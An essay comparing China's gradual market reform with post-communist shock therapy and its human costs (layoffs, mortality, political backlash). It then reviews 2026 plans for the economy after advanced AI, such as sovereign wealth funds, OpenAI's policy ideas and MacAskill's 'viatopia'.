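The gap between plan and market prices made some people in China rich. In the example, anyone who got hold of the toolmaker's 100 units could make 100 by reselling them. The argument that nobody loses assumes the toolmaker is a single owner, but it was usually a state firm. When a manager resold the firm's steel and kept the profit, the firm lost what the system was supposed to protect. Bramall, in the journal *Modern China*, traces much of the country's present wealth inequality to people who bought cheaply in the state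 sector and sold at market prices. The same kind of trade had enriched managers in late communist Poland.

The package reformers wanted to end the dual track partly because of this corruption. Weber describes two occasions when they nearly succeeded. In 1986 Zhao Ziyang, the premier, was preparing to adjust the prices of energy and raw materials in one step and then free them. Other economists, who had surveyed a large sample of Chinese state firms and studied the reforms in Hungary and Yugoslavia, persuaded him to stop. State firms could not dismiss workers or go bankrupt, so these economists expected them to pass on higher costs instead of using less energy and raw material. They expected prices to rise throughout the supply chain without leading firms to produce differently.

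In 1988 Deng himself pushed for a big bang. When the Politburo announced in August that it would soon free all prices, people rushed to buy goods and withdraw their savings, and Deng reversed course. Inflation reached an annual rate of 28 percent in April 1989. That spring, protesters filled Tiananmen Square, and the army crushed the movement in June. Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest, and many of the economists who had defended the dual track went into exile or fell silent.

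Weber blames the inflation on the attempt at a big bang, while the package reformers blamed loose credit. Both may have contributed, since prices were already rising when the announcement set off the panic. Tooze reports a third view from the political scientist Victor Shih, who thinks opponents of price reform knew the risk and let the crisis happen so they could take back control.

### Whether China's route was open to others

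Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in the 1990s that China's advantage came from its starting conditions, not its gradualism. Over 70 percent of its workers farmed in the late 1970s, and most of them had few subsidies or guarantees to lose. A farmer who took a job in a village factory was better off at once, so new industry could grow without closing existing factories. By contrast, a Russian steelworker got housing and a clinic from his employer and could lose both by leaving.

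Yingyi Qian correctly answers that most of China's growth came from outside agriculture, but Sachs and Woo were asking where the workers came from, and many came from farms. Vietnam also supports their argument, because it was about as rural as China, freed its prices quickly and still avoided a slump. Weber replies that South Vietnam had joined the planned economy only in 1976, so planning had not fully taken hold there before the reforms, and that China's income per head has grown faster than Vietnam's since 1990.

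Weber starts her case by comparing China with Russia. China's share of world output rose from 2.2 percent in 1990 to about an eighth in 2017, while Russia's fell from 3.7 to about 2 percent. She concludes that a big bang in the 1980s would have undermined China's rise and perhaps destroyed its foundation.

The reviewers disagree about how far Weber's evidence supports this. Dissent's *China's Market Reformers* accepts that China's path depended on debates within the elite that could have gone the other way. Bikales (2021), in *Review of Isabella M. Weber, How China Escaped Shock Therapy*, calls the book painstakingly researched but "fundamentally flawed", and fears it will mislead readers who do not already know the debates. Tooze admires the history but thinks it leaves open why China and Russia diverged. China in the 1980s was never close to famine or civil war, and it had freed about half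 of its prices by 1989. Russia had no such room by the winter of 1991. Tooze quotes the economist Branko Milanović, who defends Russia's price reform and blames its privatization for what followed.

Weber's interviews and documents are good evidence that China's leaders nearly chose a big bang, but weaker evidence of what it would have done. China in 1988 had a working government, a growing farm sector and many new firms, so the result might have been closer to Vietnam's than to Russia's.

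China differed from eastern Europe in pace and starting conditions as well as in how open its goal was, so we cannot tell from its growth rate how much the open goal contributed. The village firms are more specific evidence of the open goal's effect. They employed tens of millions of people under a form of ownership that the standard model left out, and local governments could drop it later because nobody had declared it the goal.

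### The layoffs of the late 1990s

The dual track had protected state workers as well as state firms. From 1980 the government put most new state employees on flexible contracts, while existing employees kept their jobs for life. Yingyi Qian calls the reform of large state firms China's "miserable failure", and gives as a main reason that the party kept appointing their managers. Many state firms lost money as village, private and foreign firms took their customers.

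In 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic firms and let the rest restructure, merge or close. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". The researcher Zilan Qian reports in *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Asterisk, 2026) that over 24 million people had lost state jobs by the end of 1999, more than a fifth of the 112 million who had worked in the state sector in 1994.

The losses were concentrated in three northeastern provinces, Liaoning, Heilongjiang and Jilin, which had been the centre of socialist heavy industry. Firms in Liaoning alone were laying off nearly 1,700 workers a day. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the city of Shenyang, 80 percent of the companies that had made it famous had stopped production by the late 1990s, and half of its 300,000 industrial workers had lost their jobs. Meanwhile, the Pearl River Delta's output grew almost eightfold between 1991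 and 2001, and its population doubled.

State workers who were laid off lost more than a wage, because the work unit, or danwei, also provided housing, medical care, pensions, childcare and schools, much as Soviet factories did in their towns. Colleagues were also neighbours, and many had met their husbands or wives through the unit. The state had long called these workers the masters of the nation, and it now considered them surplus.

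The government tried to help laid-off workers. From 1998 it opened re-employment centres that paid living allowances and offered training, and gave tax breaks to firms that hired them. In 1999 it set up a minimum income for city residents. It also expanded the universities, partly to keep young people out of the job market for a few years. But the money was often too little or never arrived, and one local official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers. Most of those laid off were in their forties and fifties and had industrial skills, while the new foreign companies wanted graduates or young migrants from the countryside.

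Gradual reform had therefore postponed this harm without preventing it. The delay probably reduced the harm to the country as a whole, since by 1997 China had large private and foreign sectors that could hire some of the people who lost their jobs. It did much less for a fifty-year-old lathe operator in Shenyang, who had no say in the decision and could not vote out the people who made it.

### The "last bus" and attitudes to AI

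Zilan Qian uses this history to explain why Chinese people seem so much happier about AI than Americans do. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans.

According to Zilan Qian, people learned from the layoffs that the state regards major economic changes as inevitable and will not rescue those who fall behind. Neighbours' fortunes diverged so quickly that many people blamed the losers for being lazy or unskilled. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people feel they must seize each new opportunity or lose their place for good. People rushed to learn English around 2000 and coding in the 2010s, and in 2023 more than 250,000 paid for basic AI courses.

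On this view, people may welcome AI out of fear as well as hope, and most polls cannot separate the two motives. Zilan Qian cites figures showing that 95 percent of Chinese respondents are willing to accept AI and 49 percent believe it will replace jobs. Someone who agrees that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean that it is good for the nation, or only that nobody can safely ignore it.

This is a plausible reading of the polls, but the polls do not test it. As Zilan Qian acknowledges, many Chinese people also like new technology because it has visibly improved their lives within a single generation. One test would be to compare the northeast with the Pearl River Delta. If memories of the layoffs matter, people in the northeast should be more likely to both use AI heavily and fear for their jobs.

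People who work on AI policy in China have become more worried about employment. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan asked small groups of them to rank seven risks from AI over the coming decade. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. Meanwhile, the government is pushing AI into many industries, and Zilan Qian told Fortune (2026) that the technology may therefore reach some parts of the economy sooner in China than elsewhere.

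## Human costs and the loss of public consent

In most post-communist countries, unlike in China, people who lost their jobs could vote their governments out, and many had other grievances too. Nearly half of the region's people were poor at the end of the 1990s, and in Russia and several of its neighbours, working-age men had died in numbers that few countries have seen in peacetime.

### Who died, and when

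Life expectancy at birth for Russian men fell from 64 years in 1989 to under 58 in 1994, according to IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies*. Russian men did not regain the 1989 level until 2013. Life expectancy also fell at first in much of central Europe, but it was rising again there by 1993.

Deaths rose among men between 20 and 60 but not among people over 60. Men who had lost their jobs, lived alone or had little schooling were especially affected. The main causes were heart disease, strokes, accidents, poisoning and violence. Estimates of the region's extra deaths in the 1990s range from about 3 million to 10 million, partly because each depends on a guess about how many people would have died anyway.

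### Did privatization kill?

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it privatized at least a quarter of its large state firms, the threshold Hamm and colleagues used, within two years. After adjusting for income, price and trade reform and other differences, they found that mass privatization was associated with 12.8 percent higher death rates (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7). They thought privatization raised death rates partly through unemployment, since male unemployment rose by more than half in mass privatizers. In countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organization, the association was no longer statistically significant.

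Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, re-ran the analysis for the former Soviet republics, the only group in which the link existed. They made three changes:

- They recoded the privatization variable, because it did not match its published definition.
- They let privatization take a year or two to affect deaths.
- They allowed each country its own long-run trend in deaths.

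Any one change weakened the link substantially, and any two removed it. Controlling for separate country trends can hide part of a real effect that builds up over years, but that objection does not apply to the miscoded variable. Their longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), also found no link across Russian regions and little sign that privatisation raised mortality through unemployment. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, used the same data and also rejected the claim.

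Critics also pointed out that Poland had shock therapy without a rise in deaths like Russia's, as the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* reports. But Poland privatized slowly, so its experience is evidence about freeing prices quickly but not about mass privatization. The Czech Republic is the better counterexample, since it carried out mass privatization through vouchers and male life expectancy was rising again within a few years.

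### Twenty Russian towns

Comparing countries could not settle whether rapid privatisation raised death rates, so a team that included Stuckler, King and McKee studied Russian towns dominated by one employer. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared ten towns where the main firm had transferred at least 90 percent of its shares to private owners within two years with ten where it had transferred less than 50 percent. The team matched the towns on conditions at the start of the reforms, such as health provision, death rates and wages. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers asked residents about their parents, siblings and partners, including whether and when these relatives had died.

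Between 1992 and the end of 1998, 10.6 percent of the men studied in the fast towns died, compared with 9.3 percent in the slow towns. After adjusting for age, education, occupation, drinking, smoking and other factors, Azarova and colleagues estimated that the death rate of working-age men was 13 percent higher in the fast towns (1 to 26 percent). The estimate for women was similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

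Two checks support the result. Death rates did not differ between the two groups from 1985 to 1991, and neither did those of relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s. But the study covers only ten pairs of towns and relies on people's memories of events 20 years earlier, and whatever led local officials to privatize quickly may have affected health in other ways.

Taken at face value, the effect is still too small to explain the crisis. Russian men's premature death rate rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. Even if every town in Russia had privatized fast and this had raised deaths by 13 percent, slower privatization would have lowered the 1994 rate only to about 1,660, removing 28 percent of the rise. The confidence interval for the effect puts that share between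 2 and 51 percent.

### The alcohol explanation

Researchers agree that alcohol was the immediate cause of many deaths but dispute why men drank more. Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues (2020), in *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017*, used deaths from alcohol poisoning as an indicator of harmful drinking. Between 1984 and 2003, yearly changes in these deaths and in men's life expectancy had a correlation of −0.95.

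*The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012) links Russian deaths in the early 1990s to the end of a policy that began before the transition. From 1985 the Soviet government cut alcohol production, raised prices and restricted sales, and state alcohol sales fell by more than half. Deaths fell most in the regions where people had drunk most, and rose most in those same regions when the campaign faded. By the paper's estimate, the campaign prevented 1.6 million deaths, and its end accounts for about 2.15 million between 1992 and 1995. On this view, many of the men who died in the early 1990s were heavy drinkers whom the campaign had kept alive a few years longer.

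Their argument could also explain why the link with privatization appeared only in the former Soviet Union, whose countries had all gone through the campaign, unlike Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

In *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021) split Russia into 18 eastern regions and the rest, and concluded that the alcohol-policy theory fails outside the east. Their own figures support the theory more than this conclusion suggests, because the estimates for 1993 to 1995 outside the east are about as large as the original ones for the whole country, though less precise. They also chose the eastern group partly by finding which regions influenced the original result most, which made it more likely that the result would weaken without them.

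Their better evidence uses the measured fall in drinking during the campaign. Regions with a larger fall did not have more deaths in the early 1990s. The campaign also cannot explain why Russian men lost another 2.6 years of life expectancy between 1998 and 2002, after the rouble crisis.

Daniel Treisman, the political scientist who defended loans for shares, instead blames vodka, which officials kept cheap while other prices soared. Azarova and colleagues found that the link to vodka prices was also weaker outside the east. When they added vodka prices and the campaign to their study of the twenty towns, the effect of fast privatization stayed between 12 and 14.5 percent.

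The evidence has not supported the claim that mass privatization raised deaths across the post-communist world. It does support a narrower claim, with a wide margin of error, that men died somewhat more often in Russian company towns whose main firm was privatized quickly. The end of the anti-alcohol campaign probably explains part of the remaining rise in deaths, as do job losses and the stress that came with them. *Cross-Country Evidence on the Social Determinants of the Post-Socialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Irdam and King, 2018) reviewed 39 studies and found that economic performance, unemployment, inequality and welfare payments were among the best predictors of deaths. The studies' findings on liberalization were inconclusive.

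IZA World of Labor estimates that consumption rose by about three litres of pure alcohol per person in both Poland and Russia around 1990. Russians started from a higher level and drank more of it in binges, but differences in drinking do not fully explain why Poland's rise in deaths, unlike Russia's, was over within a few years.

### Poverty, inequality and life satisfaction

Kristen Ghodsee, an ethnographer who had worked mostly in Bulgaria, and Mitchell Orenstein, a political scientist who had worked in central Europe, disagreed about whether the transition had succeeded. They gathered data on 29 countries to settle the question and published the result as *Taking Stock of Shock* (2021). Orenstein recalls in a Review of Democracy interview, *Rising inequality in egalitarian societies* (2021), that they found strong evidence for both views. Some people and places had a short recession and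 then a long improvement, while others, sometimes in the same country, had a disaster. In eight countries, output in 2016 was still below its 1989 level.

According to a review of the book by Scheiring (2021), 191 million people, 47 percent of the region's population, lived on less than $5.50 a day in 1999. The richest tenth received almost two thirds of the growth after communism. In Hungary, GDP per head rose by about half between 1991 and 2012 (1.92 percent a year), while real household incomes fell by nearly 5 percent (0.22 percent a year). Profits sent abroad and surveys that miss high incomes may each explain some of that gap, but Hungarians who heard that the economy was doing well had good reason to doubt it.

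As Scheiring notes, the book describes outcomes but does not test causes, so we cannot estimate from its figures how much of the poverty a different policy would have avoided.

Inequality rose far less in central Europe than in the former Soviet Union and south-eastern Europe. According to IZA World of Labor, the Gini coefficient, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by four to six points in central Europe and by 10 to 20 points in the other two regions.

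For years, people in post-communist countries were less satisfied with their lives than people elsewhere. *Happiness Convergence in Transition Countries* (Guriev and Melnikov, 2018) found that this gap had closed by 2016, partly because satisfaction in the region had recovered after the financial crisis and partly because it had fallen in the comparison countries. Young, educated people on middle incomes accounted for most of the improvement in the region.

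### How Poland cushioned its reform

Poland spent much more on social protection while its output was falling. Pension spending rose from about 8 percent of GDP in 1990 to about 15 percent by the mid-1990s. The government let workers who faced layoffs retire early or claim disability pensions, and the number of old-age pensioners grew by more than 40 percent between 1989 and 1996. The government also introduced unemployment benefits, which at first went to almost anyone who registered, including people who had never had a job.

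The economists Michael Keane and Eswar Prasad found in Polish household surveys from 1985 to 1997 that earnings became much more unequal, but pensions and other transfers kept the rise in overall income inequality modest. In *Divide and Pacify* (2006), the political scientist Pieter Vanhuysse argues that early retirement in Poland and Hungary also limited protest by splitting up the workers most likely to take part, since pensioners cannot strike.

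The cost stayed high for years. Employers paid contributions of about 45 percent of wages, which made legal hiring expensive. The spending also helps explain why Poland's budget deficit returned so soon. When Poland joined the EU in 2004, only about a quarter of people aged 55 to 64 had a job, compared with about two fifths across the EU. Young families gained little from pensions, and poverty was concentrated among households with children.

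Still, the best-known big bang came with one of the region's largest expansions of welfare. Russia's did not, and in the former Soviet Union social transfers collapsed just as inequality rose. *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (2023) finds that Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia did, but that its social and economic policies offset the effect of those losses on men's deaths.

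### The return of the former communists

Voters soon turned back to the parties that had ruled them. Former communists won elections in Lithuania in 1992, Poland in 1993, and Hungary and Bulgaria in 1994. In Poland they and their allies in the peasant party took about 36 percent of the vote but nearly two thirds of the seats, because many votes on the right went to parties too small to enter parliament. In Russia the communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, got 40 percent against Yeltsin in the 1996 run-off.

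Most of these governments kept their predecessors' goals. Hungary's Socialists devalued the currency and cut benefits in 1995, and Poland's former communists went on preparing to join the EU. Bulgaria's Socialists did delay reform, and in the winter of 1996–97 banks failed, prices soared and protesters forced an early election. Voters endorsed EU membership directly in the 2003 referendums, with 77 percent of those voting in Poland and 84 percent in Hungary saying yes, though fewer than half of Hungarians took part.

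People could agree to a market economy and still object to the one they got. Orenstein recalls that many people who told pollsters they believed in markets also said the government should guarantee everyone a job. He thinks most of them probably wanted something like Germany, with dynamic markets and a lot of redistribution. Instead, they saw privatization that looked like theft. In 2006, only 30 percent of people in the region thought their country's economic situation was better than around 1989.

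### Resentment of copying

Ivan Krastev, a Bulgarian political scientist, and Stephen Holmes, an American legal scholar, offer an explanation that does not depend on incomes. In *The Light That Failed* (2019), they argue that eastern Europe's leaders copied the West's goals as well as its methods. A country can borrow methods and keep its own purposes, but copying another society's goals means admitting inferiority and letting that society judge the results, as EU officials did in their annual progress reports.

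The Western model also changed. Many Poles who wanted to join the West in 1989 pictured it as religious and patriotic, but by the 2010s it had become more secular and multicultural than they had expected. Meanwhile millions of people, often young and liberal, moved to the West rather than wait for their own countries to resemble it. Those who stayed feared that their nations were disappearing. Politicians such as Viktor Orbán could then present the rejection of liberalism as a recovery of dignity.

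The main competing explanation is economic. Jacobin's *Extreme Free-Market “Shock Therapy” in Postcommunist Eastern Europe Was a Disaster* (2022) recounts that the Polish philosopher Marcin Król, himself a liberal, concluded that "we were stupid". Król thought liberals had ignored the social costs of reform and so prepared the ground for nationalists. Scheiring and Orenstein also trace the anger to inequality and a sense that the winners had cheated.

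The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people whether they approved of the change to a market economy. Its surveys help to weigh the two explanations.

| Country | 1991 | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 80% | 71% | 85% |
| Hungary | 80% | 46% | 70% |
| Bulgaria | 73% | 53% | 55% |
| Russia | 54% | 50% | 38% |

Hungary fits the economic explanation well. Approval had collapsed by 2009, during a deep recession, when 72 percent of Hungarians said most people were worse off than under communism. Orbán won his two-thirds majority the next year.

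Poland fits this pattern less well. Law and Justice, the party that later weakened the courts, won the 2015 election after the economy had grown every year since 1992. Approval of the market economy was higher in 2019 than in 1991. But the party's most popular promises were a monthly child benefit and a lower retirement age, which suggests that many of its voters cared about how the gains were shared.

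Krastev and Holmes also have to explain why Estonia, which copied the same model under the same supervision, saw no comparable attack on its courts, and why nationalist parties grew in France and Britain, which had not copied another country's model. Imitation may have given politicians in Hungary and Poland a persuasive way to describe discontent that had other sources. In Russia, where imitation worked worst, most people had stopped approving of the change itself.

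## Plans for society after AI and how fixed their targets are

The reformers of 1989 could visit the kind of society they wanted to build, but people planning for an economy in which machines do most of the work have to imagine it or leave parts of it blank. Most of their plans leave a lot blank, and very few are complete blueprints. The closest is a proposal for a "post-growth" economy, followed by a bill in the US Senate that would create one new institution, specified in great detail, and leave most other things to later politics.

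Many of these plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best people in every field.

### A whole economic order

Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend this view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, arguing that AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it is organized around a different goal. In their view, companies competing for profit will build AI to increase output. If AI makes factories more efficient, owners will produce more instead of using fewer resources, so the strain on the environment will keep growing.

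O'Neill and colleagues want an economy that meets everyone's needs within the planet's limits. They would cap data centres' energy use and people's income and wealth. The state would guarantee jobs in fields such as mental health care, teaching and environmental repair. The main AI companies could become non-profits under collective ownership, or governments could take over the development of advanced AI, perhaps through an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Developers would concentrate on AI tools that people direct, and avoid agents that make decisions for them.

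The plan by O'Neill and colleagues covers ownership, income, work, resources and the technology itself, which is more than any other plan discussed here. But they say their list of policies is not comprehensive and that it is too early for a full economics of AGI. They also want citizens' assemblies and similar bodies to decide how much is "enough". These bodies could set the amount, but the principle of aiming for enough is fixed, because an assembly that voted for faster growth would be rejecting the plan.

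They also suggest that AGI might remove an old objection to planned economies, that nobody can do the calculations needed to run one efficiently. This answers only part of the case against Soviet planning, because factory managers also misreported what they needed and what they could produce. Faster calculation would not give managers a reason to report accurately.

### Who should own the capital

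Most other plans keep markets and ask a narrower question. If wages shrink and most income goes to the owners of machines, how does everyone else get a share? Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a comparison published by the research group Epoch AI, order the main answers by how much control over capital they give to citizens:

- **Universal basic income** is a cash payment to everyone. Citizens influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them.
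- **A public wealth fund**, also called a sovereign wealth fund, owns company shares for the public and pays out or spends the dividends. The state can then vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends even if a company moves abroad.
- **Universal basic capital** gives each citizen shares or other assets of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them. This is the closest to the vouchers of the 1990s.

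The most extreme version they describe would give each citizen a stock of equipment and a device to shut it down. They admit this sounds cartoonish, but use it to show how far control could go.

Trammell and Ho explain why control might matter. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed skilled workers and workers could strike. If machines do all the work, a strike threatens nobody, and a basic income depends on the goodwill of people who no longer need the recipients. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because every rich country already supports many people who cannot work, especially the elderly. But most elderly people worked for decades and have children who still do, so their pensions are weak evidence about a society where few people's labour is worth much.

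Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital itself rather than pay a basic income and let people buy shares with it. Many people might save too little, concentrated ownership could give the rich too much political power, and one large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Trammell and Ho do not choose between the schemes.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the Senate on 18 June 2026. Under the bill, companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of their stock. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, so an investor who owned 10 percent would end up with 5 percent. If the company later gave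 20 new shares to its staff, it would owe the Treasury another 20.

Large companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part within 90 days, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and choose representatives for company boards. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders submit, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. Board representatives could pursue these goals even at the expense of the other shareholders.

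Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, and would decide how to divide it between cash payments and services such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that the first payments could exceed $1,000 a person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person.

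The source of the cash is less clear. The bill would not force the fund to sell shares to make its payments. If the fund sold none, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends, because the other shareholders would receive as much as the fund. Patrick Schena, who studies wealth funds, calls AI companies "high-growth and cash-hungry" in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), so the early payments could be far smaller than $1,000 unless the fund sold shares. The public would also lose money if the companies' value fell, because it would own half of the shares, although Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses.

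Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, objects that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers in the bill's opening findings that AI is a public resource because companies built it from humanity's books, art, computer code and conversations. The public's claim to the stock depends largely on that premise. Someone who accepts it still needs a further reason to take half of the stock rather than a tenth. DeHaven also warns that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns a stake in them, which would be a problem with a stake of either size.

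In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported moving half of AI companies' stock into such a fund, according to Schena, but the bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 (2026), which tracks legislation, lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

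President Donald Trump has shown interest in a much looser version. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them, though no legal mechanism for this existed. A month later, Abdullahi (2026) described talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth about $125 per American, and a 5 percent annual payout would give each person about $6 a year.

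### Twenty ideas and three phases

OpenAI had already called for a public wealth fund in April 2026, in far less detail than Sanders. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as superintelligence approaches. It also calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to change them or choose among them.

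OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists eleven ideas on the economy and nine on safety and oversight. Besides the wealth fund, OpenAI suggests moving taxes from wages towards capital and AI profits, because wages may become a smaller part of national income. The Decoder says this would include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and that OpenAI also proposes trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. Health care, pensions and training would no longer depend on a person's employer. Cash support and wage insurance would expand automatically whenever disruption from AI passed a set threshold.

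Under the threshold idea, extra support would start only if needed, so someone who thinks AI will destroy few jobs and someone who thinks it will destroy most of them could both vote for the policy. They would still have to agree on how to measure the disruption and how to distinguish it from an ordinary recession.

OpenAI's goal is a market economy whose gains are widely shared, and it leaves most of the design to others. Futurism reports that OpenAI wants policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to put the first money into the fund. Futurism objects that the fund would tie poor people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to its ideas.

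Its critics mostly complained that it had settled too little. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said the ideas were familiar and the problem was "the gap between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought the ideas needed heavy political work, and that OpenAI was mainly using them as cover to avoid regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed some of the concrete suggestions, but noted that a lobbying group whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president was attacking a politician who backed similar rules. An exploratory list keeps a society's options open, but it also lets a company support a policy in principle without accepting any version of it.

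AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) arranges many of the same policies in three stages. In the near term, AI would displace particular groups of workers, and governments would respond with wage insurance, retraining and better unemployment benefits. One American wage insurance programme raised workers' chances of employment by an estimated 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself. In the medium term, AI would take over whole streams of work, and governments would have to replace lost payroll taxes with taxes on consumption, large companies or the use of AI models. In the long term, AI could do most of the valuable work, and governments might turn to universal basic capital, wealth funds or free basic services.

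Each phase is meant to prepare for the next. For example, a government that builds a fast system for paying unemployment benefits could later use it to pay dividends to everyone.

Reform in phases can still have a fixed destination, as most gradualists' plans did in the 1990s. AI Frontiers leaves the long-term choice to each country and says that no single roadmap will work everywhere, but it forecasts that AI must eventually lead to a completely new kind of economic system. This forecast already affects the early steps. AI Frontiers cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who want trials of universal basic capital to begin now because spreading ownership widely would take decades. If AI replaced far fewer workers than expected, wage insurance would still be useful, but the case for the long-term schemes would be weaker.

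### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks almost nobody has described a good society after superintelligence. Leaders of AI companies promise cures and abundance, but he does not consider that a complete vision. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposes aiming for "viatopia" rather than a blueprint. Viatopia is an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be.

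MacAskill rejects utopianism because people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. We should therefore expect later generations to be appalled by any ideal we design now.

He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper called piecemeal engineering. Superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to rank them, for example to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who always takes the next improvement may also get stuck, like a climber who only walks uphill and ends up on a small hill.

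MacAskill gives two provisional lists of what a viatopia might include. The first covers things that help a society whatever its goals: material abundance, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, gains from trade, and the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition. The second covers conditions for choosing well. People would keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win. They would make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value, and these arrangements would be hard to overturn.

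A sceptic can object that viatopia is a new name for goals that people already share. Hardly anyone opposes peace, knowledge or a lower risk of catastrophe, and a piecemeal reformer who removed the worst evils would be working towards most of the first list.

Under MacAskill's formal definition, a viatopia must have an expected value at least half that of being certain of the best feasible future. If that future is worth 100, a society with a 60 percent chance of reaching 90 and a 40 percent chance of ending up with nothing qualifies, because its expected value is 54. A safe, comfortable society that will stay at 40 forever does not, although a piecemeal reformer might be content with it. Excluding that society is controversial, because many people would prefer the certain 40. The definition is also very hard to apply, since nobody has good estimates of these probabilities.

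MacAskill's lists are less useful for guiding decisions. The first includes both material abundance and low catastrophic risk, which conflict when the choice is whether to speed up or slow down. He uses that same choice to argue against piecemeal reform, but he cannot use viatopia to settle it until he says how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. The second list has a similar tension between keeping many futures possible and making some arrangements hard to overturn. Those arrangements are the most fixed part of his proposal.

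### Limits without a destination

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in November 2026 to limit AI itself. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of limits and could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

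The limits need a measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

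Perplexity would be a poor measure on its own because it measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, can make the model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while its models kept improving in other ways. AI companies could still agree on limits if they found a better measure.

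Altman and Brockman's plan fixes one feature of the future, that people stay in control, but has no blueprint for the economy. Altman and Pachocki have also ruled out one future, which leaves many others possible. They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, and called for an international body that could slow AI development if necessary.

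### From most fixed to least fixed

The table ranks the plans by how much of the future society each one fixes in advance. It omits Trammell and Ho's comparison, which doesn't recommend a plan.

| Plan | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
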